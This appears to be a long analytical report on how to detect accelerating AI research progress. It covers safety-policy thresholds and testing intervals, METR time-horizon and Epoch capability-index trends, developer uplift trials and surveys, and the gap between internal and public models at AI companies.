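A company also has an incentive to interpret an uncertain result in its own favour, or to change the rule. In February 2026 Anthropic's threshold still referred to entry-level researchers, and the company admitted that it was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out that a model had reached it. Two weeks later it adopted a rewritten policy, with a threshold that refers to the work of large, top-tier research teams. The change may have had good reasons, since replacing one junior researcher is a poor guide to the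 pace of a whole company. Mowshowitz nevertheless expects that any leading company whose model technically crossed a threshold, in a way that seemed harmless, would find a way round it. He also expects that companies would take precautions against an obviously dangerous model that had technically not crossed the threshold.

### How often a company would have to test

Even with clear thresholds and perfect tests, the tests would have to be run often enough to catch a rapid rise in capability. Reading a flood gauge once a day may be enough on a wide river in a plain, but a mountain stream can rise from three metres to five in a morning.

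The worst case for a company is that its models pass the warning level just after a test. The next test finds this one full interval later, and the company then has to analyse the result and put its safeguards in place. The threshold protects people only if:

time from warning to danger > interval between tests + time to analyse the results + time to put safeguards in place

How much warning a threshold gives depends on how fast AI is improving. Under its early policy, Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning while models were still at least a sixfold increase in effective compute away from danger. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, this buffer lasts log 6 ÷ log g years. With ninefold growth it lasts almost ten months, so a company that tests every six months has nearly four months left to respond. If the pace doubles, to 81-fold growth, the buffer lasts less than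 five months, and models can cross it between two tests.

The first version of Anthropic's policy called for tests every three months. In October 2024, after missing a deadline by three days, the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, poor-quality tests. It also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence. It considered the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly as models grew.

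The best answer to this problem is to schedule tests by progress and not by the calendar. Anthropic's first policy did this too, by requiring a new test whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. Tests then become more frequent automatically as progress speeds up, and one always takes place before the sixfold buffer is gone. But the time left after that test still shrinks, because the company has only the growth from fourfold to sixfold in which to respond:

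| Growth in effective compute over a year | How long the sixfold buffer lasts | Time left after a test at fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 9.8 months | 67 days |
| 81-fold | 4.9 months | 34 days |
| 1,000-fold | 3.1 months | 21 days |
| 10-billion-fold | 4 weeks | 6 days |

A time horizon evaluation takes METR one to two weeks, which would use up a good part of the 21 days and all of the six. A company can run automatic benchmarks much faster, perhaps every day during training, but models are saturating these tests. A company can still learn something new from surveys, interviews and audits, but METR's audit of Anthropic took eleven weeks.

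Public reporting is slower still. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the August report covered events only up to mid-July. Governments have the same difficulty. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explains why the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, needed an early update. In the months after the first edition, the best score on a very hard exam with questions from more than 100 fields rose from about 5% to about 25%.

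Tests before a public release would also come too late for an AI research loop, which can run entirely on internal models. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, but its researchers use it. The company now reviews such models before it deploys them internally, and it first used Model 2 only where it had better controls. Mowshowitz welcomes this, but notes that the review is much shorter than the one before a public release and relies mostly on tests of earlier versions of the model.

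A company could avoid the rush by completing its safeguards before any warning, as Anthropic says it plans to do. By the time it reaches the AI research threshold, Anthropic intends to have carried out ambitious security projects and to be logging all critical AI development, with AI systems searching the logs for signs of trouble. It had started the security projects by April 2026. However, Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmaps as public targets rather than hard commitments, and Mowshowitz judged in August that it was not close to completing everything on the list. To know whether it will finish in time, the company needs to know roughly when it will reach the threshold, which again depends on the speed of progress.

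In the August report, Anthropic described its threshold, two years of progress in one, as a possible early warning, well before the real danger. It most fears AI research that compounds until effective compute grows between 1,000-fold and 10-billion-fold within a year. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, the bottom of this range is only about three times the normal pace, or one and a half times the pace at the threshold. With the older baseline of 35-fold growth, the threshold is slightly more than 1,000-fold growth in a year, so the warning would come only when growth had already reached the bottom of the dangerous range.

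## The case for tracking trends in scores

A company can apply a threshold about pace only if it can measure pace. The obvious way is to give every new model the same kind of test and plot the scores against the models' release dates. The slope of the line is the rate of progress, and an upward bend means progress is accelerating. Drawing this line doesn't require a theory of self-improvement or access to a company's secrets, and outsiders can check the arithmetic.

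A trend can also be accurate when every score in it is wrong. If a test makes all models look ten times as capable as they are, the scores are too high but their growth rate is correct. Kwa, West and colleagues found some evidence that this is true of time horizons. They rated their tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, which are features of real work such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones.

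### How METR calculates a time horizon

Most benchmarks cover too narrow a range of difficulty to show a long trend. Models from 2019 would score zero on a test that is hard today, and today's models get full marks on one that was hard in 2019. To solve this, METR measures the difficulty of each task by how long it takes a person, which puts a one-second task and a 30-hour task on the same scale.

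The original set had 170 tasks. In one of the shortest, a person identifies which of four files is a shell script, which takes about three seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests financial trades takes eight hours. These times come from more than 800 timed attempts by skilled people, totaling 2,529 hours of work. METR averages the times using the geometric mean, so the average of one hour and four hours is two hours.

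The curve that METR then fits to a model's results is logistic, which means that the chance of success falls smoothly from nearly 100% on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × d)), where d = log₂(h ÷ t)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and d is the number of doublings between them. The number b sets how steeply the curve falls. A computer searches for the values of h and b that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, d is zero and the model's chance of success is 50%.

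Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and b is 0.6. Its chance of success is 77% on a one-hour task, 23% on a 16-hour task, and 80% on a task of about 48 minutes. Its 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of its 50% horizon, the typical ratio that Kwa, West and colleagues found.

Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, a change at one end affects the other. If a model gets better at 20-hour tasks and stays the same on short ones, the best-fitting curve flattens. Its 80% point can then move to shorter tasks even though the model has not become worse at any task, as METR (2026) warns in a note on the method's limitations. This may help explain an odd result for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes was a record,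 while its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

### How the ECI joins different benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does not need human times. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds it by comparing models through the benchmarks they have in common. The method comes from school testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

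expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The number a measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Nobody knows these quantities in advance, so a computer finds the values that best match all the scores at once.

This can link models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark, and model B scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one. Model C is too good for the easy benchmark and scores 50% on the hard one. If a is 1 for both benchmarks, B is two units more able than A, and C is two units more able than B, so C is four units ahead of A. If B's developer had trained it specially for the easy benchmark, the estimate of C's lead over A would be too large. With many models and benchmarks, the errors in such links partly cancel.

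The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Companies have built their own versions. Anthropic's, the AECI, adds internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that scores on OpenAI's version have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024.

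### How fast the scores have risen

METR's published doubling times have become much shorter since its first estimate, although part of the change comes from the tasks:

| When METR published | What it measured | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Models from 2019 to 2025, original tasks | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | Models since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
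| January 2026 | Models since 2023, enlarged task set | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026 | Models since 2024, enlarged task set | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | Public models, new and harder tasks | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and retested many of the same models. The time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, to more than three and a half hours. The trend line since 2023 therefore became steeper, although the models had not changed.

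In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) gave the latest estimate, a doubling time of 3.6 months, with horizons of up to 27 hours. This is longer than the 89 days in the January revision, but it does not show a slowdown, because the tasks changed again. For the same reason, you cannot calculate the doubling time by comparing the 27 hours with Opus 4.5's 4 hours and 49 minutes a year earlier, which would give almost five months.

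Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) searches for a bend more formally. It uses four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of maths tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine learning problems. It fits eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a specific date.

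A flexible enough curve can fit any set of past scores, so Epoch judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the scores up to a certain date, checked how well the curve predicted scores over the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, partly because companies that release models more often can appear to be improving faster when they are not.

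Progress on the ECI, time horizons and the maths index had clearly sped up. The best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for other models. The reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, which is not how companies have recently been training their models. It also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so Epoch might have missed an acceleration.

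This is good evidence that repeated evaluations can detect an acceleration after a few years of data. It is much weaker evidence about takeoff speed, because forecasts from several curves that keep getting steeper were almost as good as those from the two straight lines. Two straight lines would mean that the pace rose once and then held steady, while a curve that keeps getting steeper could mean that a feedback loop has begun.

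### Work that the tests leave out

The measures that show accelerating progress mostly cover programming and maths, where a computer can check the answer. Both subjects therefore suit reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many problems and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Companies have used this method heavily since 2024. Progress could be slower on work that a computer can't check, such as choosing a research direction.

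In November, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show performance at only one point in time, and METR will need to repeat the tests before anyone can identify a trend.

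Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark trend is also misleading about ordinary research work. Using the companies' own records, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts based on benchmark scores are more than 30 times as long. A constant gap would not affect the slope, but Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. If he is right, the benchmark trend has been rising faster than the ability it is meant to track. But four months is a short period, and researchers may give models harder tasks as the models improve.

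### The newest part of the line is the least accurate

METR's first estimate of Opus 4.5's time horizon had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. The top of this range is about 11 times the bottom, or 3.5 doublings, which is roughly a year of progress at the current pace of 3.6 months per doubling. The model's true time horizon could have been five months of progress below the central estimate or seven months above it.

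The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and the result depended heavily on which ones it had chosen. The enlarged task set narrowed the interval to about 3 to 12 hours, but intervals widened again as models improved. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had.

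Errors of this size have little effect on a long trend. METR does not know whether the horizon of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, was half a second or three seconds. A line drawn from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 5.4 months with the lower figure and 6.5 months with the higher one. The sixfold uncertainty changes the doubling time by only about a month because the line covers more than 12 doublings.

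An independent reanalysis supports this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody had completed. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible consistent error in the human times could change a single model's horizon by a factor of 2.3.

But a bend in the trend is a change over a short period, where the same errors matter much more. Suppose two models come out six months apart and the true doubling time is 3.6 months, so the horizon grows by 1.7 doublings. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the measured growth could be anywhere between a slight fall and 3.7 doublings. In practice the range is somewhat narrower, because the same tasks tend to be easy or hard for different models, so the errors in the two estimates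 partly cancel.

More models would reduce the random errors, but not a mistake in the lengths of the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that would take people eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the others. If those estimates were twice as long as they should be, each model that became good enough to do these tasks would appear to gain an extra doubling, and the line would bend upward because of the error. ErnestScribbler suggests the opposite could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, because those tasks would look too short and the line would be too flat. METR's published data cannot rule this out. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also finds that a tenfold increase is much easier at some task lengths than at others, so people could still dispute the scale even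 if the timings were perfect.

### One jump or a new slope

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the company's earlier trend on the AECI. Anthropic's estimate of how much the slope had changed depended on where it placed the bend. With the bend at Opus 4.5, progress had risen from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.9 times the earlier rate. With the bend one model later, at Opus 4.6, it had risen from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.3 times the earlier rate.

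The larger estimate came from only two months, in which the index rose by about 11 points, a gain that normally takes eight or nine months. At that pace, the index would have gained 67 points in a year, compared with about 24 if Mythos Preview was a single jump and progress then returned to normal.

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which scored close to the earlier trend line. A slope fitted to Mythos Preview alone would have greatly overestimated that score. But the lower score did not prove that progress had returned to normal, because Mythos was a new series of models, probably larger than the Opus models. A fair comparison might need a separate trend for each series.

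The picture became clearer only after months of further models. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models in November could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change. The scores of unreleased models made that argument much harder, but they did not settle how steep the new slope was. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the scores behind METR's 1.9-fold estimate and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted quite well. Only the change in slope would keep adding to progress in later years, because the jump raised the level just once.

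### How late a trend detects a change

Suppose the doubling time of the time horizon suddenly falls from 7 months to 3.6. After one month, the new trend line is only about an eighth of a doubling above the old one, too little for anyone to notice. If a typical estimate may be wrong by a factor of two, the gap takes more than seven months to exceed this error. By then the best models have a horizon four times as long as when the change began, and if the change marked the start of a takeoff lasting less than a year, more than half of it would be over. A forecaster who acts on weaker evidence can notice the change sooner, but will also react to more false alarms like the 4.3-fold estimate for Mythos Preview.

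Testing adds a further delay. METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6 about two weeks after the model's release, and its estimate for Mythos Preview a month after the announcement. The scores also lag behind the feedback loop, because when a model speeds up research, the effect appears only in its successors' scores. The latest point on the trend line therefore mostly reflects how much previous models helped with research.

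The 2024 acceleration took a long time to confirm. Kwa, West and colleagues suspected it in March 2025, but they had too few recent models to be sure. METR's revision supported it in January 2026, and Epoch published its test in April, well over a year after the first reasoning models came out.

Forecasters who rely on the old slope in the meantime can make large errors. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but she had raised her forecast in case progress was speeding up. When METR estimated Opus 4.6 at 12 hours a few weeks later, she concluded that her forecast was much too low. Yet METR's November estimate of up to 27 hours is close to her forecast. The comparison is loose because the tasks changed, but her forecast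 may have been better than it looked in March.

### Different causes can produce the same bend

AI systems doing AI research probably contributed little to the acceleration that Epoch found. It coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, when companies also began to use much more reinforcement learning and to let models compute for longer before answering. Epoch could not separate the effects of these changes because they happened within a few months of one another. Together, the changes made progress two to three times as fast, an acceleration at least as large as the one METR later found at Anthropic and attributed mostly to AI's help with research.

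The causes matter because they lead to different forecasts. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that the faster trend would fade in 2026 or 2027 and time horizons would go back to doubling every seven months. When reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's computing power, the company can easily increase it tenfold. Once it uses half, the company can at most double it without buying more chips. METR's November estimate shows no sign of a slowdown yet, but the trend line doesn't show whether reinforcement learning still has room to grow or whether help from AI has replaced it as the cause of the faster trend.

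Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that progress can speed up because AI adds more research labour, or because researchers have found a productive method and each unit of effort now achieves more. Davidson thinks both have happened. The more someone doubts that AI's labour caused the acceleration, the more of it they have to attribute to improvements becoming easier. Easier improvements would also strengthen a future feedback loop, but only if improvements stay easy until AI does most of the research.

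Anthropic's recent pace is similarly disputed. According to Infobae, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. METR also cautioned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent acceleration would be a return to normal. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's earlier gains came from catching up with its competitors, which is easier than advancing the frontier.

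## The case for uplift studies

Benchmark scores can rise faster for many reasons, and a trend line doesn't separate them. An uplift study tries to measure one of these reasons directly, the help that AI gives to people who build software and AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also describes a second use of "uplift", for the help that AI might give to someone making a weapon.

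The feedback loop starts with AI helping researchers. While people still run AI research, better AI speeds it up mainly by letting them get more done. If researchers with the best models got no more done than researchers without them, it would be hard to attribute any acceleration to AI, however high the models scored on capability evaluations.

A benchmark usually tests a model alone. It leaves out the time a person spends writing instructions, waiting for the answer, and checking and fixing it, and it gives no comparison with the same work done without AI. A randomized trial covers both. In the best design, people list tasks they already planned to do, and researchers then randomize whether they may use AI on each one. The two groups of tasks should be about equally hard on average, so a large difference in time is probably due to the AI.

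Early trials had weaknesses that this design avoids. In one, developers finished 56% faster with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, but the task was to write a very basic web server, which is unlike most professional work. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a larger trial, with 4,867 developers at three companies, in which the average gain was 26% and went mostly to junior staff. Field studies like this often count lines of code or pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before merging. Both counts can rise without any more work being done, because AI may write longer code and people may split one change into several.

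### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, which involved 16 experienced open-source developers. They worked on large, mature projects that they had known for five years on average. The developers supplied real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then allowed AI for 136 tasks and ruled it out for 110.

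The tasks took about two hours each, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they worked, including time spent on any corrections after a colleague's review.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had also predicted a cut, of 39% among economists and 38% among machine learning specialists.

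The result held up against most of the obvious objections. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* points out that the slowdown did not fade, as it should have once the novelty wore off if the developers had been working especially hard without AI in order to beat it. The developers also used AI in 84% of the recordings of tasks that allowed it, so they were not ignoring the tools.

In the recordings, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output, which may explain the lost time. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also lost more time on the tasks they knew best, where an expert gains least from help and the AI lacks knowledge that nobody has written down.

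These conditions were unusually hard for AI, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. In the announcement quoted in *Study on AI Coding Tools* (2025), METR called it a "snapshot of early-2025 AI capabilities in one relevant setting". The 19% figure is now out of date, but the trial is still valuable as evidence that AI can do well on programming benchmarks and still slow down some of its users, who may not notice.

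### Developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 to see how the effect was changing. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out a whole coding task from an instruction.

The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Taken literally, these results mean the returning developers went from a clear slowdown to a probable speedup in less than a year, but METR described the data as "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup had grown.

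The main problem was that developers increasingly refused to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part, so the trial lost the people who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more developers refuse.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of the developer's time. But if the developer holds back three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show a saving of only 14%.

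Even a task in the trial could go missing after the coin toss. One developer completed none of the tasks that ruled out AI.

Agents also made it hard to record how much time developers spent on a task. A developer might start an agent on one task, work on something else for an hour and then come back to check the result. If the developer counts that hour, the agent seems slow. If not, the record depends on how well the developer remembers a day of switching between tasks. Recording time is even harder when one person runs several agents at once.

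METR thinks these problems make its estimates a likely lower bound. Since they seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, they may not hide an enormous effect among ordinary participants. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for signs of a hidden effect in the data. The average speedup was 6%. It was 12% on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain the most. Correcting for the missing people and tasks, under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, gave about 20%. But if the heaviest users of AI never joined the experiment, no reanalysis can recover their results.

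METR was more confident about the direction of the change than about its size. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says the newer models cause "material acceleration" but calls the trial method unreliable.

Better recruitment would only partly solve this, because a trial becomes more expensive as AI becomes more useful. One developer told METR that they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. At $50 an hour, METR would pay $100 for such a task if the developer used AI and $1,000 if not, and the developer would spend 18 more hours on it without AI. Trials are therefore hardest to run when AI makes enough difference to matter for takeoff.

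METR has considered several other designs, each with a drawback. It could pay more for a short, intense experiment, but this would cover less of normal work. It could set fixed tasks, but these would be less realistic. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but more people would probably refuse to join, and the trial would be worse at detecting small effects. METR's *Notes*, a running list of its smaller studies, includes work on agent transcripts and code output in 2026, but no new trial of this kind as of mid-November.

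### What people say about their own speed

Surveys avoid the refusal problem because nobody has to give up AI. They are also cheap, and a company can ask its staff about models that outsiders have never used.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how much AI increased the value of their work. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. When METR instead asked how much faster AI made them, the median answer was 3 times.

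A gap between value and speed is what we should expect when people change what they do. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day on documents, which take an hour each, and half on pull requests, which take five hours each. AI then cuts a pull request to one hour. The engineer used to finish four documents and 0.8 of a pull request in a day, and now finishes four of each. There are three reasonable ways to calculate the uplift:

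- Yesterday's work, which took eight hours, would now take 4.8. The uplift is 1.67.
- Today's work would have taken 24 hours without AI. The uplift is 3.
- If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it has risen from 1.79 to 4. The uplift is 2.24.

Someone who answers "three times faster" is telling the truth, but they produce only 2.24 times as much value in a day. The gap can be far wider when AI speeds up a slow, unimportant job. METR calls these jobs "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick, such as building an elaborate dashboard that nobody would have built by hand.

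Even when a question is well worded, people misjudge the effect. Developers in the 2025 trial were wrong by about 40 percentage points. The survey's figure of 1.3 for March 2025 is close to what those developers believed, not to what the trial measured.

The survey's reported rise from 1.3 to 2 may be unreliable, because people gave both answers at the same sitting in 2026 and the earlier number depends on memory. If people exaggerated both numbers equally, the trend could still be right, but there is little reason to think that the exaggeration stays the same as the tools change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have unusual experience with AI or strong opinions about it.

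METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have made them too cautious.

Reports from employees of AI companies are the most relevant to takeoff, because these employees do the research that could produce better AI. In a 2025 survey, Anthropic staff said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive. In early 2026, 16 employees estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with an average of 152%, or about 2.5 times as much output. In March, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams about Mythos Preview. The median respondent reported producing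 about four times as much as they would without an AI model.

The rise from 1.5 to 2.5 to 4 times may not reflect a strengthening feedback loop, because the surveys covered different people and asked different questions, and one figure is an average while another is a median. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff are estimating how long their present tasks would take by hand, which in the engineer's example gives 3 rather than 2.24.

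Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that it is unclear what Anthropic means by the fourfold figure or how much the company believes it, and that it has published almost nothing about how it ran the poll. The essay still treats careful surveys of staff and managers as one of the best measures available, especially for unreleased models. METR also recommends asking managers how much more valuable their employees' work has become, because managers may be less biased than the employees.

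### Estimates from transcripts and code

People's work with agents leaves records that don't depend on memory. METR (2026) collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful parts without AI. METR compared this estimate with the time the person spent on the session, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed a message.

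The staff members' time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The person with the largest saving usually had more than two main agents running at once, while the others ran only slightly more than one. METR's trials may not have captured some of the benefit of running agents in parallel, because they timed tasks one by one.

METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on uplift because people choose agents for the jobs that suit them, and the transcripts leave out everything else. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings gets only 2.5 times as much done over the day. The estimates of how long the work would take without AI are also rough. METR checked the language model's estimates against only 34 human ones. They were typically within a factor of two or three, and were more often too high than too low.

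Epoch AI applied a similar method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public. Epoch had three language models estimate how long each merged change by 41 core contributors would have taken by hand. A contributor's estimated output for one day exceeded 24 hours of unassisted work on 1% of working days in the last quarter of 2025 and on 8% in the second quarter of 2026. This suggests that uplift is growing among people who build AI products, but the estimates are an upper limit on that uplift, because without AI the contributors would have built less or built it differently.

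Code output can give an estimate even without a judgement of each task. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, asks what this implies about a researcher's whole output, using a standard economic formula:

researcher uplift = (growth in code output)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

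If researchers used to spend half their time coding, now produce eight times as much code, and get no help from AI with anything else, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This estimate barely changes if code and other work are better or worse substitutes than the formula assumes. If researchers can easily replace other work with coding, they will spend more time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough to produce eight times the code. If they can't, AI must be speeding up coding much more, which frees a lot of time for other work.

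The estimate is more sensitive to the quality of the code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is longer by the same factor, output has grown only 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI helping less with the most important code, and the two corrections together reduce the uplift to around 2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, although some colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

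Outside the AI companies, writing more code has often not led to more finished software. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) compared the same Microsoft engineers in different weeks and estimated that they completed 40.5% more pull requests in their heaviest weeks of Copilot use than in weeks without it. The estimate adjusts for coding time, but engineers may still have used Copilot most in weeks when their work suited it.

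Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard used records from more than 700 companies to follow the work past the writing of code. After companies introduced AI agents, they produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. But the rate at which they finished tasks and major features showed no statistically significant change. Pull requests took 49% longer to merge after submission, and reviewers asked for changes almost twice as often.

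Researchers at MIT and the Wharton School found a similar pattern among developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. Kim reports in *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* that agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by only 20%.

This is a serious warning against inferring uplift from the amount of code. It may apply less strongly to AI research, where researchers write much of the code for experiments they run once and never release it to customers. That code needs less review, but researchers still have to decide whether to believe the results.

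### Why uplift is also a snapshot

Each of these estimates is specific to the people, tools and tasks in the study. In METR's second trial, the estimated time savings were 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, though both groups worked during the same months. The difference could be due to chance, but a trial's result depends on whom the testers recruit. Open-source developers using public tools are also an imperfect guide to AI researchers whose employers give them unreleased models.

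Uplift estimates become outdated quickly too. METR began its second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. At the current pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons would more than triple over an interval that long.

Repeating the same trial every few months would show the trend in uplift, which would be much better evidence about takeoff than any single result. Suppose two companies each have an uplift of 2 today. The next generation of models raises it to 4 at the first company, but only to 2.2 at the second. The first company has a much stronger first link in its feedback loop, but a trial today would give the same result for both.

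Without waiting for new models, a trial could estimate how much one generation of progress added to uplift. It could assign each task at random to no AI, last year's best model or this year's, and compare the results. The next generation might add more or less. Participants would probably object to using last year's model almost as much as to working without AI.

Uplift describes the change in one worker's output, and estimating how much that speeds up AI progress requires further assumptions about computing power and the rest of the company. The measure becomes less useful as agents take over whole projects. If agents run experiments overnight and nobody works on them, a trial has no worker whose time it can compare with and without AI. The relevant comparison would be between an AI company with its agents and the same company without them.

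## The case for measuring research inside the companies

Every AI company has records of its own research from before its agents could do much. Comparing today's pace with those records is probably the best available way to measure how much the agents speed up research, because nobody can run the same company both with and without them. Outsiders can make the comparison only if the company gives them access.

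A takeoff driven by AI research would start inside a company, because researchers use a new model in their own work before customers get it, and some models never go on sale. AI models could help build better models more than once before anyone outside could test the results. A company's records also include how many copies of a model are doing research and how quickly training methods are improving. Facts like these could distinguish North from South, the two imaginary laboratories with identical scores.

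### The gap between internal and public models

In early November 2026, Anthropic's researchers were working with models better than any the public had used. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. A tester with access only to the public versions of Claude would have underestimated what Anthropic had available for its research.

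Leaving out unreleased models affects the measured rate of progress as well as the measured level of capability. Anthropic estimated in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model that its progress had become 1.7 times as fast. Infobae explains that METR's figure was 1.9 because it added newer, unreleased models.

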